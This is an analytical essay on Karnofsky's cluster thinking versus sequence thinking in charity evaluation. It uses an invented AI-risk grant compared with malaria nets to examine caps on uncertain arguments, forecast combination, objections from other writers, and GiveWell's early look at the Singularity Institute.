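So the space charity wins if its original estimate is more than 2,000 times as good. It does win in Karnofsky's story, though he used letters instead of numbers for the estimates. This can easily happen, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the vaccination charity saves a life for $4,000 before the cuts and $16,000 after them. The space charity spends $1 million and raises the odds of settlement by one in a billion, and settlement is worth 10¹⁵ lives. Its cost per life is $1 before the cuts and $8,000 after them. A sceptic who cuts the estimate by another 95% raises the cost to $160,000, but an enthusiast who then assumes 100 times as many future people lowers it to $1,600.

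The cluster thinker looks at the same two estimates and counts the one for vaccination as a major point in its favour, because it is strikingly good and probably not badly wrong. The estimate for space is also good but much less certain, so the cluster thinker gives it little weight, though it still counts for the space charity that its estimate stays ahead after all the cuts. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the track record all favour vaccination, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident about each of them, so they choose the vaccination charity.

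Both people used expert opinion, but the sequence thinker turned it into a percentage, which a large enough number can outweigh. The cluster thinker kept it as a separate reason, so adding zeros to the space estimate doesn't weaken it.

The cluster thinker has chosen a charity without deciding how likely space settlement is or what it would be worth. She also hasn't treated an uncertain probability as a low one. If the calculation were as reliable as an engineer's for a bridge, both styles of thinking would lead to the same choice, because no other perspective would be nearly as robust.

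Shulman suggested in the comments that some of these enormous gaps come from counting effects inconsistently. The space estimate includes future generations, while the vaccination estimate counts only the children who get the vaccine. If a donor made the most ambitious plausible case for both, Shulman didn't expect the results to be ten orders of magnitude apart. Karnofsky agreed that this would bring the estimates closer, but thought the guesses about distant effects would still be uncertain enough to change the result of the comparison.

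### A procedure for the AI risk grant

Karnofsky didn't write a recipe, but a donor could follow his description in five steps:

1. List the perspectives that bear on the choice, such as the explicit estimate, expert opinion, the track record of similar efforts, the quality of the organisation and common sense.
2. Write down which option each perspective favours and how strongly, before working out any total.
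3. Rate how robust each verdict is, meaning how likely it is to survive better information or a better model.
4. Cap the strength of each verdict according to its robustness.
5. Add up what remains and decide.

Beckstead worried that if certainty set the weights, a transparent and well-run opera charity could beat an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky answered that certainty only sets the maximum weight, as in step 4. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and only a highly certain one can outweigh everything else. We can therefore be sure that the opera charity publishes good accounts and still give that fact little weight.

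Suppose the donor scores each verdict on the $10 million AI risk grant from 0 to 10, and caps the score at 1 for low robustness, 3 for medium and 10 for high. Both the grant and the scores are invented.

| Perspective | Favours | Strength | Robustness | Points after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit estimate (200 times the benchmark) | AI risk grant | 10 | Low | 1 |
| Expert opinion | AI risk grant | 2 | Medium | 2 |
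| Track record of similar efforts | Malaria nets | 4 | Medium | 3 |
| Quality of the organisation | Malaria nets | 2 | Medium | 2 |
| Common sense | Malaria nets | 1 | Medium | 1 |

The explicit estimate gets a low rating because, even after shrinkage, the grant had a 31% chance of being worse than nets, and that figure left out the possibility of harm. Expert opinion gets only 2 points because AI researchers who worry about extinction support the cause more clearly than they support this charity.

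The AI risk grant wins by 12 points to 7 without the caps, but nets win by 6 to 3 with them. Replacing the estimate of 200 with Salamon's 40,000 doesn't change the capped scores. But if the donor learns that AI developers have used the charity's earlier research, and now prefers its organisation by 2 points, the grant wins by 5 to 4.

Nets stay ahead as long as the cap for low robustness is below 4, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cap. It depends more on whether the perspectives are independent. Track record, organisation and common sense might all favour nets for the same reason, that people have been handing them out for a long time. If the donor treats these three as a single reason worth 3 points, the totals are tied. Karnofsky admitted that his simplified model assumed independence and so exaggerated how much robustness each additional perspective adds.

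The track record could also count twice, because the donor's prior already reflected experience with other charities. A donor who enters the shrunken figure in the table should therefore reduce the points for track record. The donor would still cap the estimate, because Karnofsky thought an estimate based on weak evidence deserves less weight even after a Bayesian adjustment.

When the perspectives disagree sharply, adding up the points may be premature. Owen Cotton-Barratt noted in a comment on the post that if two models give radically different answers with similar confidence, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth probably isn't halfway between them. The donor should then look for the mistake.

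### Does the cap lead to better decisions?

Karnofsky's first argument was that a single bad guess can ruin a long chain of reasoning. His example came from Robin Hanson's *Break Cryonics Down* (2009), about freezing people's bodies or heads after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson listed ten conditions for success, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. He gave nine of them an 80% chance and one a 50% chance, so

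0.8⁹ × 0.5 = 6.7%

If one of the 80% figures should have been 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked a condition equally unlikely to hold, the true chance is below one in a million. One of his readers accepted all ten conditions but used different probabilities and got about 1 in 7 million. The reader then described this as roughly one in a billion, which adds another error of more than a factor of 100.

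This is a good reason to distrust a chain, but it doesn't justify a cap by itself. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI risk estimate is 1,000 times too high and a 50% chance that it is right. The expected number of lives saved falls only from 400,000 to about 200,000. For it to fall much further, the donor has to believe that such estimates are hardly ever right, or that people overlook fatal conditions far more often than they overlook other routes to success. Karnofsky did believe that omissions usually make unusual plans look better than they are.

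He also asked readers to imagine being drunk and working out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. You could discount the conclusion for drunkenness, but you would be choosing the discount while drunk. A fixed limit on the weight of any strange argument protects you better. This seems right as long as you set the limit while sober. A donor who rates the robustness of each perspective after becoming excited about one of them has the same problem, because the excitement can distort the ratings. Karnofsky accepted that the comparison fits less well the more rational you are relative to other people, but he warned that it is easy to overrate yourself.

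The same example supports regression to normality, the principle that stranger implications need more robust support. Karnofsky compared the world to a market. An amateur stock picker should assume that professionals have already noticed anything useful, and a donor new to a subject should be similarly slow to conclude that everyone else has missed a huge opportunity. He wanted the strictest standard for arguments that justify nearby harm by pointing to distant benefits, as some violent Marxists did. That concern hardly applies to a legal gift to a research charity, where the main downside is that the donor doesn't spend the money on nets.

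What seems normal also changes. In 2011, when most people found the idea of an AI catastrophe bizarre, a donor might have given nets 3 points for common sense instead of 1. That difference reflects partly better evidence about AI and partly fashion. Karnofsky conceded that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to very bad beliefs.

Karnofsky also expected most of the good that a donation does to come from effects nobody has thought of, which an estimate built from a list of outcomes leaves out. He thought that people could predict these effects from some other perspectives. Expert opinion, for example, often suggests which way the arguments you haven't heard yet will point. He based this on impressions, not a count of cases. The claim is plausible for an organisation's quality, since capable staff will probably use opportunities that weren't in the plan. It is less plausible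 that the track record of malaria charities predicts the unforeseen effects of AI research.

His remaining argument was that cluster thinking encourages people to investigate, though he expected few readers to find this persuasive. In a single model, one or two parameters often dominate, and they tend to be ones nobody can learn much about, such as the value of settling space, so people keep debating them. A cluster thinker sees many uncertainties worth clearing up. The caps also give advocates a reason to do better research. In the table, making the estimate 200 times larger adds nothing to the AI charity's score, while making it highly robust would add 9 points. As with the weather-control case, this is an argument against careless use of expected value more than against expected value itself.

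### The evidence from forecasting

Karnofsky also claimed that cluster thinking resembles the methods of successful forecasters. He quoted the election forecaster Nate Silver, who worries whenever his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'. Silver drew on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, which found that the better political forecasters were "foxes", who combine many kinds of information, rather than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Karnofsky added that if one component of a forecasting system differed from the others by a factor of 10¹⁰, people would suspect a coding error.

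A lot of evidence shows that combining forecasts reduces error. Clemen (1989) reviewed two decades of research and called the results "virtually unanimous". J. Scott Armstrong's review, *Combining Forecasts*, covered 30 comparisons in which researchers gave every forecast equal weight. Combining reduced error relative to a typical individual forecast by about 12.5% on average, with a range of 3% to 24%.

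The gains can be larger when the methods differ. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Combining forecasts*, studied six US elections using four methods, including quantitative models and a betting market. Combining them reduced the error by 16% to 59%. The improvement was greater when the forecasts used different methods and data, and when there was more uncertainty.

These results support looking at an AI risk grant from several angles, but they give less support to the caps. The researchers combined forecasts of a single quantity, such as a vote share, and could check the answer afterwards. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a grant prevents extinction. The typical gain is also modest. A 12.5% reduction, if it applied here, would lower the grant's error from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

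A plain average doesn't sandbox any forecast either. If four forecasts are 1 and the fifth is 200, their average is about 41. Armstrong recommended a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts, when combining five or more methods. The trimmed mean in this example is 1. Trimming is the closest method in this research to Karnofsky's cap, and Karnofsky himself mentioned discarding outliers as a common adjustment.

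The evidence for elaborate weights is weaker still. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) describes a continuing puzzle in the field, that simple averages often beat averages that use estimated optimal weights. A donor could take this as a reason not to agonise over the caps. If each perspective in the table had one vote, nets would still win, by three to two.

Combining opinions sometimes supports a more extreme estimate than their average. Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) cites the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasters, which got its lowest errors by averaging people's probabilities and then moving the average further from 50%. This probably worked because each forecaster knew only some of the evidence and was therefore cautious. If several people have independent reasons to think an AI charity is good, a donor may be justified in being more confident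 than any of them.

### Why Karnofsky still wanted more sequence thinking

Although Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions, he thought the world needed more sequence thinking. He felt his fellow effective altruists deferred too little to what seems normal, but that most people deferred far too much. Following a chain of reasoning while ignoring conventional opinion is a good way to find ideas that most people have missed. It also corrects people's tendency to react much the same way to large and small numbers.

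He had made this mistake himself. He at first resisted the arguments for giving to poor countries instead of rich ones, for the gains from letting workers move between countries, and for concern about the worst global catastrophes, which looked to him like naive chains of logic. He later found that people had researched these arguments far more thoroughly than he had assumed, and came to think all three causes were extremely important.

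Sequence thinking is easier to discuss because other people can see each assumption and object to it. Karnofsky thought that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more good by forcing its staff to examine their views than by ranking charities. A cluster thinker asked for a reason may give a single poor one, because the belief rests on many impressions that are hard to put into words. This can look just like making excuses, and Karnofsky admitted that he often confused the two.

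Karnofsky explained how to change a cluster thinker's mind. If someone finds no flaw in your argument but still gives it little weight, repeating that it has no flaw won't help. You can research its assumptions further, or find unrelated evidence for the same conclusion. Karnofsky took the argument for giving to poor countries more seriously after learning that people he respected agreed with it, that even sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were impressive, and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox.

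This left the problem of what to do with a new idea that is promising but probably wrong. Karnofsky's rule was to bet on it if the bet helps people test the idea, improve it and spread what is good in it, and doesn't get in the way of better bets on other new ideas. His example was GiveWell, whose recommendations in 2006 and 2007 used cost-per-life figures that turned out to be too optimistic, so the donations did less direct good than donors expected. But donors who openly followed GiveWell's advice also brought it attention while it was improving quickly, which quiet donations to the same charities would not have done.

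The rule allows someone to act on an idea without doing everything it implies. Karnofsky thought a person could reasonably promote Peter Singer's argument for giving much more to charity without giving as much as the argument requires. Someone with little money might act on one or two such ideas, while a large funder could support several causes at once, even if their assumptions contradict each other. By this reasoning, a funder could support work on AI risk before being convinced by the case for it.

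For the donor with $10 million, the rule favours a smaller first gift that pays for something informative, such as an outside review of the charity's research. The donor would learn very little from a $10 million grant that only lets the charity continue as before.

### Related ideas

Karnofsky did not claim the idea was original, and he listed several similar proposals. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), is about making predictions. An outside view predicts from what happened in similar cases, rather than from the details of how something works, as an inside view does. People who rely on a single outside view tend to argue about which cases are similar, so Muehlhauser recommended using several and weighting each by its relevance. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general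 liking for Asian food, and settle on a Thai place.

Muehlhauser then allowed an adjustment for solid inside knowledge. If the diner has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, the earlier prediction is of little use. Karnofsky thought this fitted his own approach, since a model that deserves high confidence can outweigh the others. But Muehlhauser made this adjustment a separate step, and he was more concerned with relevance than with capping extreme claims.

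One of his examples suggests how good inside knowledge has to be to support a forecast. The speed of individual computer processors rose for decades and then stalled around 2004. When a reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, a researcher went through the chip industry's published roadmaps. Engineers had identified the obstacles well in advance, but the researcher found nobody who had said that progress would stall, and the roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 projected speeds that proved far too high.

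Jonah Sinick, who had worked at GiveWell, recommended relying on many independent weak arguments instead of one relatively strong one. He had spent a lot of time looking for a single strong argument for or against donating to reduce AI risk, and his opinion kept changing as he learned more. To illustrate his approach, he gave six weak arguments that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's income. If the arguments are independent and each has a 50% chance of being wrong, the chance that all six are wrong is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Because they weren't fully independent, he settled on roughly 90% confidence in the claim.

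Sinick was assessing whether a claim is true, whereas Karnofsky was choosing an action and could do so without settling such questions. Sinick's method also depends heavily on the arguments being independent of each other. For example, an investor may like a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend it and talented people are joining, even though a bubble explains all three.

Beckstead proposed believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He suggested finding out what such people think, working out what you know that they don't, and then judging how they would respond to it. You can still disagree with nearly everyone if you have good reason to think your evidence would persuade them. Karnofsky treated common sense as one of several perspectives, while Beckstead made it the starting point for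 all of them, though he said its output could also serve as one model in a larger combination.

Beckstead thought his approach was weakest when defying common sense has a large upside and little downside, and people will soon find out whether they were right. An AI risk grant may have the upside, but the donor could wait decades to find out. He would have the donor try to persuade a wide range of capable people that the grant is a good idea, which is harder than beating them in an argument.

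But Beckstead didn't think common sense supported ignoring the distant future. Most sensible people would agree that better education or government today helps later generations cope with their problems. In his view, a donor who treats all such long-term effects as zero because nobody has measured them is making a strong claim that common sense rejects.

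## Objections to limiting the weight of uncertain arguments

Readers raised most of the objections to cluster thinking within a few weeks, in the comments on GiveWell's 2014 post. Some count against a fixed cap on uncertain arguments, like the one in the donor's scoring table. Others apply to a mathematical model that Karnofsky published with the post, and are weaker objections to his general advice to look at a decision from several angles.

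### A much larger universe

Robert Wiblin, best known for hosting the 80,000 Hours podcast, imagined two charities, one that makes it more likely that people will settle space and one that helps people but has no effect on settlement. At first we believe that the universe contains only the solar system. The space charity gets the maximum score for possible impact, 5 out of 5, but loses once we consider the other criteria. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, so the universe is 10²² times as large as we thought. When we score the charities again, the space charity still loses, because its score for possible impact was already at the maximum.

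The donor's table has this problem too, since malaria nets would still beat the AI risk grant by 6 points to 3 if the grant's estimate were 10²² times higher.

Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical result but may lower the average one, because its rare mistakes happen when one consideration matters far more than the others. Suppose a method leads to the better option in 999 of 1,000 decisions, saving one extra life each time, but misses a chance to save 10,000 lives in the remaining one. On average, it saves about nine fewer lives per decision than always choosing the opposite option would.

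Karnofsky didn't accept that cluster thinking trades a worse average for a better median. He thought that in cases like the drunk person working out whether to jump, sequence thinkers make plainly irrational choices, not just choices that usually turn out badly. He also said that an ideal reasoner maximising expected value could easily respond to the discovery as the cluster thinker does.

For the space charity's adjusted value not to move at all, as that second reply requires, the discovery would have to make the estimate much less reliable. There is no obvious reason why good astronomy would do that, so Wiblin is right about fixed caps. If the donor is sure that settlement is now worth 10²² times as much and that nothing else has changed, the charity's true value has risen by the same factor, whatever it was before. The donor's old prior was about a smaller universe and is out of date.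 Even a donor who kept the old prior and gave the estimate a weight of 0.1, as in the running example, would raise the charity's adjusted value by a factor of about 160 (2.2 orders of magnitude).

His example also depends on the second charity having no effect at all on settlement. Suppose that each dollar spent vaccinating children raises the chance of settlement by a thousandth as much as a dollar given to the space charity, perhaps because healthier countries grow faster. The space charity can then be at most about 1,000 times as good, however large the universe is.

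This is why Shulman wanted donors to make the most ambitious plausible case for both charities. As a second example, he said that if political campaigns generally achieve more per dollar than direct services, comparing one cause's campaigns with another cause's services will make the first cause look better than it is. He also complained that people often don't make clear whether a figure comes from one model or from everything they know.

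Karnofsky replied that cluster thinking had made him sceptical of claims about massive differences before he had thought about indirect effects. He saw this as an advantage, because a cluster thinker can reach a sensible conclusion without getting as many things right. But Shulman's correction seems better than a cap when a donor can make it, since it removes only the false part of a difference.

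### The nuclear meltdown

Beckstead worried about decisions in which the only arguments you are confident in concern trivial things. For example, you might be confident that an action would be weird, rude and against company policy, but also be able to imagine a way in which not doing it would cause a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a method that would let you act on that possibility even if you weren't at all sure about it.

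Karnofsky gave the same answer as for the opera charity, that certainty only limits how much an argument can count. This answer deals less clearly with the meltdown. In the donor's scoring system, three trivial but certain arguments would score 1 point each. The meltdown would score 10 before the cap. If its robustness is low, the cap would reduce its score to 1, and it would lose 3 to 1. If its robustness is medium, it would tie.

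Karnofsky gave a better answer in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, where he endorsed the rule that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of. A cluster thinker can be confident in that rule without being confident about any particular risk, and can count it as a separate perspective. If the donor adds the rule to the table, with a strength of 3 and medium robustness, the AI risk grant gains enough points to tie with the nets at 6 each.

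Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments makes the result depend heavily on which perspectives the donor remembers to list. The best response to an uncertain warning is often to consult a relevant expert, such as an engineer.

### "I have nine other arguments"

Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, pointed out that cluster thinking closely resembles rationalisation. In both, when someone refutes one of your arguments, you produce another, regardless of how much either had to do with your original conclusion. She asked how to tell them apart, in oneself and in others. Karnofsky often confused the two, and gave the other person's view an intermediate amount of weight until he had decided which he was seeing.

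Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. Someone with ten arguments for a view can see one refuted and fall back on the other nine, and critics rarely bother to refute several at once. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one fails badly.

Sinick's six weak arguments, each with an independent 50% chance of being wrong, show why this matters. After one fails, the chance that the remaining five are all wrong is 1 in 32, so the conclusion is still about 97% safe. But suppose the failure also suggests that the person wasn't careful in choosing the arguments, and that each of the others has an 80% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is then

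0.8⁵ = 33%

and the conclusion is only 67% safe. A person who never looks back at the other arguments will go on feeling 97% sure.

Karnofsky agreed that people can rationalise with cluster thinking, but added that they can do so with sequence thinking too, although its transparency helps if they seek criticism. The objection shows that outsiders have little reason to trust a cluster thinker who hasn't written anything down, even if cluster thinking is the right way to make a decision. A grantmaker who spends other people's money needs that trust.

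### Are there really two styles?

Some people object that sequence thinking and cluster thinking can't be cleanly separated. Each guess in a chain of reasoning can rest on expert opinion, past cases and common sense, so a sequence thinker may be weighing several perspectives at every step. And a cluster thinker who gives each perspective a weight and adds up the results has built a single model of the decision, as a sequence thinker does.

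Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubted that the Copenhagen Consensus was a good example of sequence thinking, though Karnofsky treated it as a leading one. The project estimates benefit-cost ratios for different ways to help the world. Todd noted that it also discusses the weaknesses of each estimate, and that a panel of economists makes the final ranking and often departs from the order of the ratios. Karnofsky replied that there were few if any pure examples, and that this was about as close as people usually get, since nearly all the published reasoning concerned the ratios and the panel didn't seem to explain its changes.

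Another commenter, Michael Miller, objected that a cluster thinker has only their own beliefs about other perspectives, and those beliefs may be wrong. Karnofsky said he only meant using different models, such as one based on past cases and one based on a calculation. Miller's point still matters when one of the perspectives is expert opinion, because a donor can easily misjudge what the experts think.

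These complaints show that the styles shouldn't be defined by the number of models someone uses. The styles still clearly differ in that multiplying the result of a weak calculation by 1,000 can change a sequence thinker's decision, but not that of a cluster thinker who firmly caps the calculation's weight.

### Perspectives as probability distributions

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky tried to show that an ideal reasoner would do something similar to cluster thinking. He compared a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads with one that pays $100 if a business goes public. The investor has no idea how to judge the business's chances, guesses 60%, and lowers this to 50% to be safe. Both bets then have an expected value of $50, but Karnofsky thought the estimate for the second should carry less weight. An investor who usually picks losers, for example, might reasonably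 take the first bet and refuse the second.

In his model, each perspective i gives an expected value eᵢ for an action. The donor then imagines improving that perspective with more information and better thinking, and describes where its answer might end up with a probability distribution Fᵢ, which has mean eᵢ and standard deviation uᵢ. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked out how to combine the distributions. With n perspectives, the combined density at each value x is proportional to the geometric mean of the separate densities:

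[F₁(x) × F₂(x) × … × Fₙ(x)]^(1/n)

If the distributions are normal, the combined mean is

(e₁ ÷ u₁² + … + eₙ ÷ uₙ²) ÷ (1 ÷ u₁² + … + 1 ÷ uₙ²)

This is the shrinkage formula again, with the prior as one of the perspectives.

Multiplying the densities would give the same mean for normal distributions. Karnofsky and Steinhardt preferred the geometric mean because it counts a new fact only once, whereas multiplying three perspectives that all reflect the fact counts it three times. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this settled the matter, since a donor who assumes that exactly one model is right also counts the fact once if the donor updates the probability of each model.

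He also found a mistake in Karnofsky's claim that a nearly flat distribution, which represents almost complete ignorance, has a negligible effect on whatever it is combined with. This is true when distributions are multiplied, but the geometric mean of a distribution and a flat one is close to the square root of the first, which is more spread out than the original. Steinhardt agreed and explained that they had started with multiplication and forgotten to change the paragraph.

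In the running example, the donor's prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and a mean of 1.9 times the malaria benchmark. Taking the geometric mean of this prior and a distribution that is flat on a log scale raises the standard deviation to 0.71 and the mean to 3.8. The grant's expected value doubles even though the flat distribution contains no information. The geometric mean therefore fails as a general rule, but this doesn't refute the idea of giving less weight to noisier perspectives.

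### Beckstead's two models

Beckstead tested the formula with two models of the same action. One gives a value of 1,000 with an error of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with an error of 100. The combined value is

(1,000 ÷ 10² + 10,000 ÷ 100²) ÷ (1 ÷ 10² + 1 ÷ 100²) = 11 ÷ 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, because it implies that the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. He also saw no good reason why swapping the two errors should make such a difference. His instinct was to give each model a probability of being right and average the values:

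0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,500

| Rule | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's formula | 1,089 |
| The same formula with the two errors swapped | 9,911 |
| The same formula on a log scale | about 3,160 |
| Even-odds mixture | 5,500 |

The third row shows another weakness. The formula gives more weight to the lower estimate only because it measures errors in units of value instead of percentages. Both errors are 1% of their estimates, so on a log scale the two models are equally precise and would get equal weight.

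Karnofsky found the answer of 1,089 reasonable because the first model's estimate is much less uncertain than the second's. He thought the example seemed strange because the two distributions hardly overlap. The problem is worse than that, because 1,089 is about 9 standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so anyone who trusted either model would rule it out.

His more useful reply was that the two rules apply in different situations. He agreed that Beckstead's mixture is correct when only one of the competing models is right. But he thought real decisions more often involve several overlapping ways of looking at the same thing, and that a mixture doesn't account for how reliable each of them is.

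If two surveyors measure the same field and one has better instruments, we should average their results and give more weight to that surveyor's. But suppose one measured the north field, the other measured the south field, and we don't know which field we are buying. To estimate its expected size, we should weight each measurement by the chance that we are buying that field. Measuring the north field with better instruments doesn't make it any more likely that we are buying that field.

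An AI risk grant involves both. The explicit estimate and the track record of similar charities each give a rough indication of how much good the grant does. But whether making AI safe is easy or hard has two rival answers, and averaging them before calculating the expected value gives the wrong result, as in the earlier example, where averaging gave 400,000 lives and the true expected value was 80,000.

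Cotton-Barratt thought that neither rule could be exactly right, because none of our models is entirely accurate and they don't give independent information. Beckstead's two models also disagree so sharply that Cotton-Barratt's advice to look for a mistake applies. If two independent readings of one quantity have errors of 10 and 100, a difference of 9,000 between them is about 90 standard deviations of their combined error, so at least one of the stated errors must be far too small.

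### Counting the same model twice

Cotton-Barratt also raised the case of someone who has two models, A and B, and then notices a slight variation of A. Adding the variation can change the combined answer a lot, even though the person has learned almost nothing.

In the running example, the donor's prior and the estimate of 200 combine to give a median of 1.7 times the benchmark. Suppose the donor changes one minor assumption, gets 200 again with the same error, and adds the result as a third model. The median rises to 2.6, as it would with an independent second estimate. Ten versions of the calculation would raise it to 16.

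Another reader, Colin Rust, supplied the correction. Put the variances and covariances of all the errors in a table, treat it as a matrix, and call the entries of its inverse Wᵢⱼ. The combination with the smallest error is then

(sum of Wᵢⱼ × eⱼ) ÷ (sum of Wᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over every i and j. This doesn't require normal distributions, only finite variances. If the errors in the two versions of the estimate have a correlation of 0.95, the adjusted median stays at 1.7. Karnofsky added a note to his page pointing to Rust's formula. So this objection has a solution in principle, but a donor who can only guess the correlations can still make a favourite cause look better by describing it in several ways.

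### A start-up with two different values

Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, described a woman called Alice whose friend is starting a company to make a smartphone operating system. For $1,000 she can buy 1% of it. She has three models of what her stake will be worth in five years:

- If the company succeeds, it could be worth $20 billion. She guesses that the chance is 1 in 10,000, which makes her stake worth $20,000, but she could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way.
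- Investors like her typically turn $1,000 into about $1,454 over five years.
- Of two friends who have looked at the company, one thinks it is a bad investment and the other expects to lose half the money. That suggests $500.

Karnofsky reported that these combine to about $960. Cotton-Barratt noticed that this was a median, although the framework is about expected values, and said the example gave readers the illusion of understanding it. Karnofsky conceded that he should have included a warning, added one, and gave both sets of figures:

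| Value of Alice's stake | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: chance of a huge success | $22,545 | about $156 billion |
| Model 2: typical investors | $1,456 | $2,463 |
| Model 3: her friends' opinions | $512 | $2,495 |
| All three combined | $961 | $5,289 |
| Combined, with model 1 far more optimistic and far more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| Combined, with model 1 more robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

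The choice between median and mean reverses Alice's decision. By the median she gets back slightly less than the $1,000 she puts in, and by the mean she gets back five times as much. Even her friends' pessimistic opinions have a mean of nearly $2,500.

The example's main lesson still holds. In the fifth row, Karnofsky raised the first model's value to $10⁵⁰ and made it correspondingly less certain, and the combined median and mean hardly changed. Making the model more robust raises both a great deal. Cotton-Barratt thought the extra optimism had more than doubled the mean, but he seems to have read the wrong figure, since $11,674 comes from the more robust version.

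The $156 billion mean is still a sign of an error. Alice's 1% would be worth $200 million if the company were certain to succeed, yet about 9% of the distribution lies above that. Moving that 9% down to $200 million reduces the mean to about $24 million, which is still over 1,000 times her best guess. It stays this high because she thinks the chance of success could be 10% instead of 1 in 10,000, and the average of her possible answers is much closer to the high end. By Karnofsky's own definition, the distribution should have had a mean of $20,000.

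### One credible model

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Chappell (2025) turned this effect into a general argument. If you give even a 1% probability to a model in which the stakes are enormous, then the expected stakes are enormous, and it hardly matters how many other credible models imply that they are small. He was answering the philosopher David Thorstad, who had criticised the "time of perils" hypothesis as probably false. According to this hypothesis, the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period. Chappell replied that the hypothesis only needs a non-negligible probability for work on extinction risk to be hugely valuable.

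This is Beckstead's mixture rule with very unequal values. Suppose the donor gives a 99% probability to the AI risk grant being exactly as good as malaria nets, and 1% to the estimate of 200 times being right. Then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.99

so the grant is on average about three times as good as nets. With Salamon's figure of 40,000, it is about 401 times as good.

Chappell allows two exceptions. An equally credible model in which the same action does enormous harm can cancel the benefit. People may also give a claim an extremely small probability if they sincerely think it deserves one, which is how he dismisses Pascal's muggers.

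A commenter on his post, Toby Crisford, at first objected that everyone has to give tiny probabilities to something. Someone who takes a very long future seriously must think that extinction in any particular distant century is extremely unlikely, and that can look just as overconfident as dismissing the time of perils. He later withdrew the objection after working through a case in which the risk falls slowly. If the chance of extinction in century N is 1/N for those who reach it, the chance of surviving past century N is also about 1/N, and the chance of dying out in that particular century is about 1/N². If a future of N centuries has a value proportional to N, each century adds about 1/N to the expected value, and the sum

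1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

grows without limit. No single probability looks unreasonable, but the expected value of the future is infinite. Crisford still had reservations about letting small chances of high stakes govern decisions.

His calculation would not reassure a cluster thinker. If the future has infinite expected value, so does any action that makes survival slightly more likely, however little evidence there is for it. A donor then cannot rank one such action above another.

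A standard argument against refusing such gambles starts with a large benefit that you would receive for certain. You can trade it for a 99% chance of a benefit ten times as large, then keep trading, each time multiplying the benefit by ten and the chance by 0.99. After 1,000 trades, the chance is about 1 in 23,000 and the benefit is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large. Each trade looks good, but anyone who rejects the final gamble must reject at least one of them.

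Karnofsky's position mostly avoids this because he objected only to small probabilities that are poorly supported. But a similar argument can be made using small losses of robustness instead of small losses of probability. In the donor's table, an argument that drops from medium to low robustness can lose two-thirds of its points at once, even if its claimed benefit becomes ten times as large. Smoother caps would avoid the sudden drop, but a donor with any firm cap must sometimes turn down a much larger benefit because the evidence is slightly weaker.

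Chappell's argument is strongest when people agree that a model has a 1% chance of being right, and much weaker when they choose 1% only because it sounds modest. Karnofsky had warned in 2014 about people who don't feel confident enough to assign a probability below one in a million, and so conclude that a charity claiming to save 10⁵⁰ lives has an expected value of at least 10⁴⁴ lives. He pointed out that he wouldn't offer million-to-one odds against a flying spaghetti monster standing behind him, because he would have so much to lose. His refusal wouldn't mean that the monster had a one-in-a-million chance of being there. A donor needs evidence for a probability of 1%, just as for any other. If Salamon's figure has a 0.01% chance of being right instead, the AI risk grant is about 5 times as good as nets, not 401 times.

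Donors also lack good evidence about which rule to use. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* argues similarly that the evidence for any one way of handling uncertainty between moral views is weak, and that different ways can give radically different results. For the estimate of 200, the choice of rule hardly matters, since the mixture with a 1% probability gives 3.0 times the benchmark and shrinkage gave a mean of 3.1. But for Salamon's 40,000, the mixture gives 401 and shrinkage gives 5.2.

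## GiveWell's assessment of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky used the Singularity Institute as a test case for these ideas. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that he intended to learn more about AI risk and could change his mind in either direction. Over the next two years he interviewed the institute's staff, argued with one of its donors by email for six weeks, and published a long critique. He looked at the institute's arguments, staff and record, and at what people who knew more about AI seemed to think of it, but didn't try to calculate a cost per life.

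### The interview of February 2011

When Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and other representatives, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do substantially more with substantially more money. The representatives had no immediate plans for using extra money. They mentioned better living and working quarters, and a project to make sense of the research on subjects such as nutrition, though that project might end up outside the institute. Later, a team to build a safe AI could cost several million dollars a year.

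This answer matters more to a donor than anything the two sides said about the probability of catastrophe. Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar depends on the next dollar reducing the risk, and in early 2011 the next dollar would probably have gone into reserves. Karnofsky concluded that the institute wasn't yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors, which left the question of what to tell its existing donors.

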